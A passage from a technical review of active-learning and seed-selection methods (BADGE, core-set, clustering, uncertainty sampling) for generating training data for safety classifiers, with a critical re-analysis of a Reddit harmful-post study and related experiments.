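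BADGE then uses k-means++ to draw texts one at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance between a text's gradient and the nearest gradient already chosen. If the copies in A were exact, their gradients would be identical, so once one was chosen, the probability of choosing another would be zero. BADGE would take one post from A and all three from B.

A developer does not have to set a balance between uncertainty and variety, which saves the labels that testing different settings would use. The method has to compute distances between gradients, which takes more computation as the gradients get larger. With a hidden layer of 768 numbers, each gradient has 1,536 numbers for a two-class guard and 76,800 for a classifier with 100 categories.

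### Regions where the learner is confidently wrong

Suppose the real health forum also has 40 posts that sell injections as "garden supplies", and the learner gives each a violation probability of 0.02. Each post's entropy is then 0.14 bits, so thousands of other posts rank above them. Nobody labels them, so the learner never trains on them and their scores stay low in the next round.

*AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) calls this kind of failure path dependence. Uncertainty sampling keeps refining whatever boundary the learner drew first. If the first labelled violations all come from one cluster, the labelling budget can run out before sampling reaches another. *Dirichlet Active Learning* (2023) shows the same failure in a small artificial dataset, where margin sampling never visited a region in which the labels really were uncertain.

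Picking two texts from every cluster would include two of the garden-supplies posts, whatever their scores. But not every rule that combines clusters with uncertainty would include them. Cluster-Margin would miss these posts because it discards texts with large margins before it picks from the clusters.

BADGE would be very unlikely to choose harmful texts that the classifier confidently labels harmless. If the classifier gives such a text a 0.02 probability of being harmful, the gradient has a length of 0.03, because BADGE computes it as if the prediction of "harmless" were correct. With the true label, the length would be 1.39, or 49 times as much. Ash and colleagues prove that the gradient for the predicted label is never longer than the gradient for any other label. They present its length as a conservative estimate of a text's influence, and it underestimates that influence most when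 the classifier is confidently wrong.

Some methods keep a random portion in every batch as a safeguard. *Active learning using region-based sampling* (2023) adds background sampling of the whole pool because a region that looked settled may turn out to have the opposite label. Markov and colleagues also included random picks, which kept part of their data representative of real traffic. But random picks are unlikely to find rare regions. When only 40 of 200,000 posts are about garden supplies, 100 random picks have about a 2% chance of including one.

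Clustering can also miss these posts, because an embedding model could easily group them with real gardening posts. The two most uncertain texts in that cluster might then be about pesticides, and the injections would not be picked.

### The cold start

There is no learner before the first round, and after it the learner may have trained on only 20 or 30 labels. Researchers call this the cold start. A network trained on so little data overfits, so a probability of 0.5 may be very weak evidence about the text.

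Poor estimates may not be the only reason that picking examples by uncertainty fails at this stage. Hacohen and colleagues trained a network on a fully labelled image set and used its more reliable uncertainty estimates to choose examples for a new network. The new network did even worse than networks trained on examples chosen by ordinary uncertainty rules.

They explain this with a simple model. Suppose 80% of the pool is easy to learn and 20% is hard, so that the hard part needs ten times as many labels to reach the same error. If the error in the easy part after m labels is e^(−m), and the developer starts from a random sample of size m, an extra label reduces the total error more in the easy part as long as

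e^(−0.78m) > 0.025.

This holds until m is about 4.7, after which extra labels are more useful in the hard part. The unit of m is arbitrary, so 4.7 is not a number of texts. The lesson is to start with typical examples and move to confusing ones later. All of the experiments used images, in most cases with 1 to 10 labels per class in each round, and they did not settle how to find the switching point for a given task.

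The results on text are similar. In Guo and colleagues' tests, 128 examples picked by entropy missed at least one of the 14 classes in a set of Wikipedia extracts. Core-set, which ignores uncertainty, missed at least one of the six classes in a set of questions. Random picks missed none. A developer who wants seeds for every category of a policy could therefore do worse with either rule than by picking at random.

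TypiClust and k-means can pick seeds without labels or a trained learner. *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) also starts without a trained learner, clustering texts by which words a language model predicts poorly. Guo and colleagues point out that how hard a text is to predict can have little to do with the task. An unusual drug name might make a post hard to predict without making it a borderline example of a sale.

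DEUCE gets a rough guess at each text's class from a language model not trained on the task. It puts the text into a template with two blanks, one for the text's meaning and one for its category. It then scores each class by comparing the model's internal representation of the second blank with those of the class names. DEUCE spreads its picks over both the texts and the predicted classes, and prefers groups of similar texts with uncertain predictions. For a safety classifier, the simplest alternative is probably to use an existing guard model's scores in the first round, provided its policy is close to the new one.

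### Practical choices

The embedding model determines which texts count as similar. Lesci and Vlachos used fixed embeddings from a general sentence encoder, MPNet, and estimate that computing them takes about as much computation as one round of scoring the pool. Citovsky and colleagues used the learner's own hidden layer, which reflects the task better once the learner is good. Early on it can be misleading, and Ash and colleagues found that core-set often did worse than random choice when the network's representations were poor. A general encoder is therefore safer for the first rounds. It will mostly group texts by subject, so a post selling tablets and a post warning about people who sell them may share a cluster. This can be useful, because uncertainty sampling can then pick the texts in that cluster near the decision boundary. However, many encoders process only the first few hundred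 tokens, so a violation at the end of a long prompt may not affect which cluster the prompt falls in.

The number of clusters sets the balance between variety and uncertainty. With a single cluster, taking the most uncertain texts per cluster is the same as ranking by entropy alone. If there are too few clusters, rare violations disappear into large groups of ordinary posts, and if there are too many, near-identical posts end up in separate clusters and the batch fills with copies again. TypiClust's formula is a reasonable starting point for one pick per cluster, and a developer who wants two or more needs correspondingly fewer clusters.

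Large batches require less retraining but contain more redundant texts. Lesci and Vlachos labelled 25 texts at a time, while Markov and colleagues labelled about 2,000. Small batches make sense early, when each round changes the learner a lot, as long as labellers don't have to wait long between rounds.

Waiting time also depends on the size of the pool. Lesci and Vlachos's AnchorAL reduces it by running the selection rule on a small part of the pool. In each round it takes 10 labelled examples per class, chosen to be far apart, and retrieves the 50 unlabelled texts nearest to each example. With two classes, that gives at most 1,000 texts to score. In a test on Wikipedia comments, of which 1% were toxic, entropy selection over the whole pool had produced about 2,900 labels when it reached the six-hour limit. With AnchorAL it produced about 4,200, and choosing the texts took only 2.6 minutes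 in total. AnchorAL needs at least one labelled example of each class, so it cannot solve the cold-start problem.

Removing near-duplicates before selection would have fixed the original worked example without any clustering. With one copy left in A, picking four posts by entropy would select that copy and all three posts in B. The usual method keeps only one text from any group whose embeddings are closer than some threshold. A loose threshold is risky for safety data, because "selling my tablets" and "not selling my tablets" may have very similar embeddings, and the classifier has to learn the difference between them. Reading a sample of the removed texts is worthwhile before settling on a threshold.

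Quotas protect rare classes, but a developer can't set quotas by label before the texts are labelled. The developer can instead group texts by predicted class or other information, such as which part of the forum they came from. Markov and colleagues weighted such groups by the square root of their size, so a group with 10,000 texts supplies 10 times as many picks as a group with 100, instead of 100 times as many. AnchorAL starts its search from the same number of labelled examples for each class, however rare the class is. In a test on a rare product category, retrieving 5,000 neighbours for each example instead of 50 reduced its score on that category from 73.5 to 68.3. Lesci and Vlachos attribute such losses to the common class, which dominates when the search is too wide.

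### Choosing seeds as prompts

A seed also serves as a prompt, so a text can be a good seed even if other texts need a label more. The learner may be certain about a post full of spelling mistakes, but the post is still useful if the generator has never been shown that style. Ren, Jia and colleagues (2025) base a selection rule on this idea in their SynAlign system, described in *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching*.

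SynAlign gives every real text an uncertainty of 1. This number has nothing to do with whether the text breaks a policy. It measures how different the text is from those that the generator has already received, and it comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which information about one point also reduces uncertainty about nearby points. The similarity between two texts at distance d is

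κ = exp(−d / 2τ),

where τ, the bandwidth, sets how far the effect of each text reaches. The sampling goes as follows:

1. Pick the text with the highest uncertainty, along with its nearest neighbours.
2. Show them to the generator, which summarises their style and content and writes new texts from the summary.
3. Set the uncertainty of the texts just shown to 0, and reduce that of every other text according to its similarity to all those shown so far.
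4. Repeat until every text's uncertainty is below a threshold.

If only one text has been shown and we ignore the noise term in Ren and colleagues' formula, another text with similarity κ to it keeps an uncertainty of 1 − κ². With τ at 0.5, the uncertainty falls to 0.18 for a text at distance 0.1 but only to 0.91 for one at distance 1.2, which remains a strong candidate for the next prompt. Doubling τ would lower the distant text's uncertainty to 0.70, so fewer prompts would cover the pool. With s texts shown, the update requires inverting an s × s matrix, which becomes slow once s exceeds several thousand.

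The rule resembles core-set with a softer measure of distance, and it too tends to pick outliers. A corrupted message is unlike everything else, so SynAlign will eventually give it to the generator to imitate. SynAlign also shows the generator rare styles about as often as common ones. Ren and colleagues correct this afterwards by resampling the generated texts so that their overall distribution matches that of the real ones.

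Surana, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Zero-Data Bootstrapping for Conversational Recommender Systems*, tried two other rules on film reviews, which they used as seeds for conversations about what to watch. They could not use label uncertainty, because they chose all the seeds before there was anything to train on. One of their rules gives each review a set of probabilities of belonging to each cluster. It favours reviews that lie between clusters and whose probabilities differ from the average of those already chosen. The other rule scores a review by

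log(1 + xᵀΛx),

where x is its embedding and Λ is a matrix that shrinks in the directions that earlier picks have covered. For embeddings of length 1, the first pick scores log 2, or 0.69. An exact copy of it would then score only 0.41, but a review at right angles to it would still score 0.69.

When generation happens in rounds, the learner's uncertainty can again guide the choice of seeds. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, chose mathematics and logic problems as seeds according to how unsure a small model was of its own answers. They also adapted BADGE, compressing its gradients with a random projection because a language model's last layer is so large. The generator wrote harder problems than average when given seeds that were hard for the small model. If the same is true of policy violations, a seed to which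 the learner assigns a probability near 0.5 should produce more texts near the boundary than a seed it classifies with confidence.

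## A complete run of the loop on Reddit posts

In October 2024, Hassan and two colleagues released the study that introduced the clustered selection rule described in the previous section. They presented it at a workshop in Miami that November, and describe it as the first work to guide a language model's generation with clustering and active learning. Its models are now old. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the texts, and the classifiers are all relatives of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The scores are therefore out of date, but the tables are detailed enough to check the main claims.

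### The posts and the classes

The team collected up to 1,000 posts from each of 15 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), about 14,000 in total. They chose subreddits to match their classes, such as r/depression for self-harm and r/LegalAdvice for legal problems. The six classes are self-harm, medical advice, legal advice, financial advice, non-medical emergencies (such as fires and crimes), and not harmful. The first five count as harmful because, under the team's policy, a general chatbot should not handle them by itself. A post asking "What is this rash?" is therefore classed as harmful, and the classifier mostly has to recognise what a post is about.

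Two graduate students labelled 150 posts to train the first learner, another 150 for development and 2,700 for testing. Their agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa or a similar measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 11,000 posts remained for the pool.

Because the subreddits matched the classes, harmful posts are far more common in this pool than in ordinary chatbot traffic. In the test set, 74% of posts belong to one of the five harmful classes. Emergencies, the rarest class, make up 3.0%, which is 75 times the share of self-harm that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's prompts. The study therefore can't show how well the loop would work when violations are as rare as they often are in real traffic.

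### The loop step by step

1. Compute an embedding for every post in the pool, and cluster the embeddings once.
2. Train the learner, a version of BERT, on the 150 starting labels.
3. Calculate the entropy of the learner's predictions for each post, and take the posts with the highest entropy from each cluster, 20 in all.
4. Have a person label those 20 posts.
5. Give GPT-3.5-turbo each post with its label, and ask for five variations that deserve the same label.
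6. Add the 20 posts and their 100 variations to the training set, retrain the learner and go back to step 3.

Five rounds produce 100 seeds and 500 variations. With the starting labels, that makes 750 training examples, of which a person labelled 250. Hassan and colleagues don't give the number of clusters, but they used 10 in related work, which here would mean two posts from each cluster per round.

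GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the question about the rash as "Is this skin reddening normal?", which belongs in the same class. Another seed, labelled as an emergency, was a question about where to buy antidote pens for nerve agents. One of its variations was "How can I get EpiPen for severe allergies?", which looks more like a medical question. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the seed's label, but the published loop has no separate step for catching variations that no longer fit it.

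The team ran the same procedure with three other selection rules, each with its own 100 seeds and 500 variations. One picked posts at random, another picked the most uncertain posts in the whole pool, and the third used core-set selection. The dataset has 5,400 texts in total. People labelled 3,400 of them, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the other 2,000.

Two of the authors had tried the clustered rule before, without generation. Hassan and Alikhani (2023), in *D-CALM*, used it as a baseline on eight text datasets. Their own method, which they expected to do better, gave more labels to clusters where the learner made more mistakes. From a batch of N labels, cluster i gets

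N × (1 − Aᵢ) / Σ (1 − Aⱼ),

where Aᵢ is the learner's accuracy on labelled development examples in that cluster and the sum runs over all clusters. With 20 labels and two clusters, where accuracy is 90% and 60%, the first gets 4 and the second 16. The method then splits each cluster into as many parts as it has labels to spend, and takes the most uncertain text from each part. With BERT as the learner, this beat the equal split in 28 of 40 comparisons. The 2024 study went back to the equal split anyway. One possible reason is that 150 development posts spread over 10 clusters would leave about 15 in each, which is too few to estimate accuracy well.

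### What each rule picked

The counts below include seeds and variations, so dividing by six gives roughly the number of seeds.

| Class | Share of test set | Random | Most uncertain | Core-set | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 16.2% | 96 | 116 | 66 | 115 |
| Medical advice | 17.6% | 180 | 88 | 115 | 121 |
| Legal advice | 18.5% | 84 | 90 | 137 | 87 |
| Financial advice | 18.4% | 84 | 112 | 90 | 94 |
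| Emergency | 3.0% | 12 | 24 | 0 | 30 |
| Not harmful | 26.3% | 144 | 170 | 192 | 153 |
| Standard deviation of the counts | | 57.6 | 47.6 | 65.3 | 41.4 |

(Only the random column consists entirely of multiples of six. In the other three, some variations must have ended up in a different class from their seed, or some seeds must have had more or fewer than five variations.)

Hassan and colleagues conclude that clustering finds more of the rare classes without needing to know how common they are. This conclusion depends on a difference of three posts, because the 30 emergency texts in the clustered set come from 5 seed posts and the 12 in the random set come from 2. If emergencies are as common in the pool as in the test set, 100 posts picked at random would include five or more emergencies about 19% of the time.

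They also point to the lower standard deviation as a sign of more even coverage. Most of the difference from random choice comes from medical posts, though. The random set had 30 medical seeds, when a pool like the test set would give about 18. The chance of drawing 30 or more from such a pool is well under 1%, so either the draw was very unlucky or the pool differed from the test set. A typical random draw from a pool like the test set would have a standard deviation of about 50. Clustering still looks more even than that, but by roughly half the margin in the table.

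### Scores with and without generated text

The team trained five classifiers on each set. Two are versions of BERT. The "cased" version, which distinguishes capital letters from lowercase, was also the learner. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained more, and the two DistilBERTs are smaller models trained to imitate BERT. Each cell shows macro F1 without the generated texts, then with them.

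| Classifier | Starting labels only | Random | Most uncertain | Core-set | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased (the learner) | 40.7 | 43.2 → 63.7 | 38.9 → 63.2 | 38.7 → 66.1 | 49.7 → 66.3 |
| BERT, uncased | 36.7 | 52.7 → 66.0 | 55.8 → 65.4 | 46.9 → 66.5 | 55.8 → 65.6 |
| RoBERTa | 61.6 | 64.2 → 67.2 | 64.2 → 68.2 | 63.7 → 66.3 | 64.3 → 71.6 |
| DistilBERT, cased | 19.0 | 59.3 → 57.5 | 57.2 → 63.9 | 61.8 → 63.4 | 59.4 → 65.1 |
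| DistilBERT, uncased | 57.1 | 40.8 → 65.4 | 52.0 → 66.3 | 41.3 → 65.8 | 50.0 → 70.0 |
| Average | 43.0 | 52.0 → 64.0 | 53.6 → 65.4 | 50.5 → 65.6 | 55.8 → 67.7 |

Clustered choice has the best average in both settings. With generated texts, it beats random choice on four of the five classifiers and loses narrowly on uncased BERT, where core-set does best.

On average, generation adds 11.9 points whether the seeds are chosen by clustering or at random, and clustering adds 3.8 points with or without generated texts. These averages don't support the "strong synergy" that Hassan and colleagues report between generation and clustered choice, because synergy would make clustered seeds gain more from generation than random seeds do.

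The claim seems to come from the results for RoBERTa, the best classifier, where the advantage of clustered over random seeds grew from 0.1 points to 4.4 once the generated texts were added. The advantage also grew for cased DistilBERT, from 0.1 to 7.6. But it shrank for the other three: from 6.5 to 2.6 for the learner, from 9.2 to 4.6 for uncased DistilBERT, and from 3.1 to slightly below zero for uncased BERT. The paper's text also overstates RoBERTa's advantage by giving its score with random seeds as 66.0, while the table has 67.2.

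### Where the extra points come from

With generated texts, clustered seeds raise macro F1 by almost 4 points over random seeds but barely change average accuracy, which goes from 76.4% to 76.8%. The obvious explanation is a gain on emergencies, which have only 82 posts in the test set but count for a sixth of macro F1.

A classifier that never predicts an emergency has an F1 of zero on that class, so its macro F1 is 66 if it averages 79 on the other five. Four of the five classifiers trained on core-set seeds scored within half a point of 66, and their training data contained only the five emergencies in the starting labels. Most of the other classifiers trained with generated texts scored between 63 and 67, so they probably missed nearly all the emergencies too. Only three of the 20 results are above 68, and two of those came from clustered seeds.

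RoBERTa's improvement may come from only a few posts. Its recall averaged over the six classes was 68.0% with random seeds and 71.8% with clustered ones. If recall changed only on emergencies, RoBERTa caught about 19 more of them with clustered seeds. Its accuracy rose by 0.6 points, or about 16 more correct posts in the whole test set. These figures are close enough to suggest that RoBERTa learned to recognise some emergencies and otherwise performed about the same.

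That would be a useful result, since the clustering was meant to find rare classes. But the better scores and the better coverage would then be one finding, which depends on the same three extra seeds and their variations. The study's fairness result would be part of that finding too. The standard deviation of RoBERTa's error rates across classes fell from 33.8 with random seeds to 29.7 with clustered ones. The random-seed figure is close to the standard deviation of about 33 that a classifier would have if it missed every emergency and 20% of everything else.

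Some of the remaining mistakes are debatable. For example, RoBERTa classified a request for advice about an unexpected $25,000 inheritance as financial, but the annotator had labelled it legal.

### How much could be chance

Each score in the table is a single number with no spread over repeated runs, and some of the numbers are strange. Uncased DistilBERT scored 57.1 with the 150 starting labels. Adding 100 random labels reduced its score to 40.8, and adding 100 labels chosen by any of the other rules also reduced it. Extra labels should not do that much harm, so training on so few texts is probably unstable. Differences of 4 points are hard to interpret when a score can change by 16 points for this reason.

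*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that BERT's scores varied widely when only the random seed changed, especially on small datasets. The seed is a number that sets the order of the training data and the initial values of new weights. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) reports that differences of 1–5% are common in many experiments and can change which model scores best. The differences can be much larger, as when *Persuasion Index* (2026) trained RoBERTa ten times on the same data and F1 averaged 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.16.

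The order of the examples may matter more than their content. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) trained translation models on 100 different random sets of 100 sentence pairs. The sets produced different scores, but measures of the model's uncertainty about each set and of the set's variety explained only 5–15% of the differences. The order of the pairs explained more than their content did. Translation is a different task from classification, but the number of examples is similar.

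Averaging over five classifiers removes some of this noise, because they were trained separately. It can't correct for an unlucky choice of posts, since all five used the same 100 random posts, including the 30 medical ones. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that building datasets from scratch limited how many experiments they could run. A second random set would have required another 100 labels, but retraining the classifiers with different random seeds would not have required any.

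The evidence for the gain from generation is stronger. The gain is about three times as large as the one from clustering, and scores rose in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Its cause is less clear. The study has no control group trained on 600 human-labelled posts in place of 100 seeds and 500 variations, so we can't tell how useful a variation is compared with another real post. The generated texts also triple the training set, from 250 examples to 750. If the classifiers made the same number of passes over each set, they made three times as many updates with the larger one, which alone could help a model that had barely begun to learn the task. Training on six copies of each seed would have tested this without any extra labelling.

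### Using the same seeds for another classifier

The learner selects seeds that are difficult for it to classify, but different texts may be difficult for another classifier. Developers often replace their classifiers, and they would need new labels each time if the seeds only suited the model that selected them.

*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) had given developers reason to worry that data chosen by one model may be no better than random data for training another. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace tested three kinds of text classifier on four datasets, training each classifier on data chosen by the others. The chosen data beat random data in only 37.5% of these transfers, compared with 60.9% when the same model chose the data and trained on it. On film reviews, one network reached 67.2% accuracy with random data and 65.1% with data chosen by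 a simpler classifier.

In Hassan and colleagues' study, the data transferred well to other classifiers. With generated texts, using clustered rather than random seeds raised the learner's score by 2.6 points and the other four classifiers' scores by an average of 4.1 points. The uncertainty about single runs applies here too, and all four classifiers are closely related to the learner.

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) provide stronger evidence in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another model of the same generation, on four text datasets. One model chose the data, 50 texts at a time up to 1,500, and another trained on it. They repeated each experiment with 20 starting sets. For each rule, the table shows how many of the 24 transfers did significantly better than random data, significantly worse, or neither.

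| Rule | Whole run: better / no different / worse | After the first 500 labels: better / no different / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 10 / 3 / 11 | 19 / 2 / 3 |
| Core-set | 10 / 10 / 4 | 16 / 6 / 2 |
| BADGE | 20 / 2 / 2 | 21 / 3 / 0 |

To find out why some transfers work, the researchers compared the batches of texts that two models would choose in the same round. They matched each text in one batch with a similar text in the other, then averaged the distances between the pairs. Transfers succeeded more often when this average distance was small, although the correlations were weak (between −0.11 and −0.38). The distance depended more on the selection rule than on the pair of models.

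Jelenić and colleagues suggest that different models draw roughly the same boundary between classes. BADGE selects texts from all along the boundary in every round, so it selects similar batches for different models. Entropy tends to select many texts from one small stretch, which differs between models in early rounds. After enough rounds, each model's data covers most of the boundary, so the datasets end up similar. Core-set relies on distances in a model's own embeddings, which differ more between models than the boundary does.

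Hassan and colleagues had only 250 human labels, so they were in the early phase where plain entropy transfers worst. But their rule also spreads its picks across clusters, and it clusters the pool only once, so the clusters don't change as the learner does. It should therefore behave more like BADGE than plain entropy, but Jelenić and colleagues did not test this rule.

Some evidence suggests that training data chosen with a small model can also help a much larger one. *An Active Learning Framework for Inclusive Generation by Large Language Models* (Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024), a companion study on writing replies to hateful posts, used a model of 220 million parameters to choose training data. Human judges accepted 75.8% of that model's replies after training on clustered picks and 65.0% after training on random ones. Trained on the same picks, Mistral-7B, which is about 30 times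 as large, improved from 85.8% to 89.3%. On a second task, rewriting offensive posts politely, Mistral scored 99.5% with either set, which left almost no room for improvement.

Using a small model to choose training data for a large one saves computation, because the small model does the repeated scoring of the pool. But the large model may lose some of the benefit of selection. *BLADE* (2026) compared ways of selecting general training text for a language model with 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 32.3 with random text, 37.2 with text chosen by a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 43.8 when the large model chose its own. This is probably because a small model can mistake hard but learnable texts for noise and discard them.

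Entropy selection has a different weakness. It selects texts that are difficult for the learner, so a small learner may use up the labelling budget on posts that a larger classifier could classify easily. As a compromise, a developer who plans to train a larger guard could let the small learner choose the seeds in the early rounds, then train the larger model on the labels collected so far and use its uncertainty to choose the seeds in the last rounds.

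## How much careful seed choice gains over random choice

Hassan and colleagues compared selection rules using 100 seeds per rule and ran each comparison once, which is too little evidence to settle whether careful seed choice is worth the effort. A larger experiment repeated its runs, but used mathematics and logic problems instead of safety data. Careful choice beat random choice there too. However, choosing seeds by uncertainty alone worked best, and choosing for variety did little better than choosing at random, which is roughly the opposite of the Reddit result.

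### The best controlled comparison

Kessler and colleagues used four sets of problems, each with a different learner of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Problems | Learner | Seed pool | Share of pool picked per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Mistral-7B | 7,473 | 13% |
| Easier competition mathematics | Llama-3-8B | 3,504 | 29% |
| True-or-false logic puzzles | Qwen1.5-7B | 2,880 | 35% |
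| Game of 24 (making 24 from four numbers) | Qwen2.5-7B | 2,217 | 45% |

In each round, a selection rule picked 1,000 problems as seeds. A generator wrote one new problem from each seed, with a worked answer. The learner then trained from scratch on all the problems generated so far. Random choice doesn't depend on the learner, so it is equivalent to generating the whole dataset in advance. The team ran each experiment three times.

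The main comparison included five alternatives to random choice. The uncertainty rule picked problems where the learner gave its own answer a low probability. BADGE selected for both uncertainty and variety. A third rule used a separate reward model to find the learner's worst answers, and a fourth used GPT-4o as a judge to compare the learner's answers with GPT-4o's own. Lion used the same kind of judge but took half its seeds from easy problems and half from hard ones.

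Random choice needed 33% to 100% more generated examples to match the best rule. This range somewhat overstates the gain from careful selection, because the best rule is whichever one did best on that set of problems, and a developer has to choose a rule beforehand. Kessler and colleagues counted how often each rule beat each of the others across all datasets and sizes. Uncertainty won most often. The GPT-4o judge helped less and cost far more, while BADGE and Lion did little better than random. A win required only that the gap between two averages exceed the sum of their standard errors. With only three runs, this test is lenient, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

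Some plausible rules did worse than random choice. The reward model favoured long answers, so it chose poorly on the Game of 24. Picking problems that the learner had answered wrongly worked well on three sets but badly on school mathematics. The uncertainty rule also depended on taking the 1,000 highest-scoring seeds. Drawing seeds with probabilities based on their scores instead gave picks almost indistinguishable from random ones.

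### What generated texts inherit from their seeds

Choosing an uncertain seed does not guarantee an uncertain example. Kessler and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the learner's loss on a seed and its loss on the problem generated from it. But when they compared whole sets by their medians, they found a strong rank correlation between the difficulty of the seeds and the difficulty of the problems.

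Both findings can be true because noise averages out over many problems. Suppose the correlation between the difficulty of a single seed and that of the problem generated from it is 0.2, and a rule picks seeds that are one standard deviation harder than average. The generated problems will then be 0.2 standard deviations harder on average. In a set of 1,000 problems, chance typically moves the average by about 0.03, so the difference is easy to see. In a set of 100 it moves the average by 0.10, and in a set of 20 by 0.22, which is more than the effect.

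A strong rank correlation also doesn't measure how much of the seeds' extra difficulty carries over to the generated problems. In this example, only a fifth does. In three of the four tasks, the generator's prompt also included five other problems from the pool, which may have weakened the seed's influence.

On the health forum, many variations on seeds with scores near 0.5 will therefore still be easy for the learner to classify. Scoring the variations with the learner takes little compute, so a developer who wants boundary examples can select again after generation, keeping only the variations that score near 0.5.

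### Why variety may matter more for safety data

With generated texts included, Hassan and colleagues' uncertainty rule beat random choice by 1.4 points, and adding clusters raised the advantage to 3.8 points. Variety helped in one study and not the other. This may be partly chance, but differences between the two studies could also explain it.

The scoring is probably the most important difference. Kessler and colleagues measured the share of test problems that the learner solved, so a kind of problem that makes up 3% of the test counts for 3% of the score. The Reddit emergencies were just as rare, but macro F1 gave them much more weight. The clustered seeds also gained almost nothing over random ones when scored on plain accuracy.

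The studies also differ in batch size. Hassan and colleagues picked 20 posts at a time from about 11,000, and near-copies can easily fill a batch that small. A batch that takes 13–45% of the pool will usually contain some variety whatever selection rule is used. The mathematics study also started with capable language models, while the Reddit learner was a BERT model trained on 150 posts, so its uncertainty was a weaker guide to which posts to pick.

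Kessler and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they did not test: generation is noisy, and variety-seeking rules make the noise worse. Surana and colleagues got a different result with film reviews. Both of their variety-seeking rules produced better training data than random choice, by a margin that depended on the budget, while choosing the films with the most reviews often did worse. A recommender has to name films from a long catalogue, so covering the less common ones may help it in the same way that covering rare violations helps a safety classifier.

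The studies also measure different savings. The 33–100% figure refers to generated examples, which are cheap, whereas the main expense for a safety classifier is often having people label the seeds. A developer can easily make up for random choice if it only requires generating more text. Careful selection is worth much more if random choice would mean labelling twice as many posts, but the mathematics experiment did not measure the effect on labelling.

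### Hate-speech results from 2026

Two 2026 studies of hate speech compared rules for choosing which real comments to label. Neither generated any text, so they show whether the rules find useful comments but not whether those comments make good seeds.

In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) searched about 31,600 comments for hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of them. In one experiment, the classifier started with 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, and 50 from outside the target class. Each rule then picked 100 comments per round for labelling. The researchers tested whether the rules would find hatred of other religions, which also broke the policy.

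Uncertainty sampling mostly failed. The main classifier then caught about one of the 63 test comments that attacked other religions (2%), fewer than after random sampling. It caught about 35 (55%) after discriminative active learning, which trains a second classifier to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones, then picks the texts that look least like the labelled set. This method doesn't use the main classifier's predictions, so it can pick a violation that the main classifier classifies as harmless with high confidence. Two variants that used those predictions to balance the classes found fewer of the missing comments.

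The rule's overall F1 did not differ significantly from the best rule's, so anyone looking only at F1 would have missed most of this. Precision stayed below 0.2 for every rule, so more than four in five flagged comments were false alarms. In a similar test on news articles, almost every rule found the missing topic, and uncertainty sampling had some of the best F1 scores. The danger therefore seems greatest when the category is hard to recognise. If a developer used the uncertain picks as seeds, generation could widen the gap by adding several variations on the one kind of hate speech already covered.

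Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026) found that careful selection had no reliable advantage over random choice. They trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, starting with 30 labels and adding 50 at a time up to 530. They tested two uncertainty rules, as well as core-set and BADGE, with four classifiers and ten runs each. But hostile comments were not rare in their data. A language model had already removed about 91% of the original comments as off-topic, and human labellers found 21.7% of the comments in the evaluation set hostile. At that rate, 500 random picks would include more than 100 hostile comments.

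Labelling costs raise a further doubt about the value of careful selection. Having GPT-5.2 label all 25,974 comments in the filtered pool cost $28, while 530 human labels cost $44. Classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels also did considerably better than those trained on human labels. If a model can label the entire pool this well, the developer no longer needs to choose which posts to label. They still need to choose which posts to show the generator, but they can use the provisional labels to do so.

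### Seeds picked by experts

In an older study, *Guiding Generative Language Models for Data Augmentation in Few-Shot Text Classification*, Edwards, Ushio and colleagues (2022) tested seed choice for generation directly, with a much weaker generator, GPT-2. They added 5 to 20 generated texts per class to 5 or 10 real ones. Their main dataset consisted of safeguarding reports, which review the events before a serious incident. Two practitioners working for the Welsh Government read 100 passages and marked 57 as good examples of their theme, and the seeds came from those 57.

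The table gives macro F1, averaged here over the study's four combinations of real and generated texts. In each case, the team fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 for each class.

| Dataset | No generated text | Random seeds | Seeds with most nouns | Seeds spread over subclasses | Expert-approved seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarding, passages | 30.0 | 28.5 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| Safeguarding, sentences | 23.8 | 23.8 | 31.8 | 30.3 | 33.8 |
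| Newsgroup posts | 52.4 | 60.5 | 55.8 | 59.2 | – |
| Toxic comments | 43.3 | 45.0 | 44.5 | 42.7 | – |

On the safeguarding reports, random seeds were no better than adding no generated data, while expert-approved seeds beat random ones by 6.5 and 10 points. On newsgroup posts, random seeds did best. Edwards and colleagues think GPT-2 needed less guidance there because its training data contained similar text. If so, careful choice should matter less with current generators, except for slang or specialist language that is rare in their training data. The study's significance tests compared generation with no generation, so they don't show whether the differences between careful and random choice were significant.

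The toxic-comment scores are very weak evidence about seed choice, because none of the classifiers in that comparison got more than 50.2% of comments right, and guessing between two classes would get about 50%.

The experts looked for typical examples of each theme rather than uncertain ones. They succeeded with only 5 or 10 real texts per class, which is consistent with the advice to start with typical examples and move to confusing ones later.

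### Searching for seeds by trial and error

A developer can also judge seeds by their results. *AUTOGETS* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that picks a set of seeds from one class, has GPT-3.5 write new texts from them, then retrains and tests the classifier. It repeats this many times and keeps the set with the best score. Two of its three search methods move a window across a map of the texts and draw seeds from inside it. The third, a genetic algorithm, makes new sets by recombining earlier ones.

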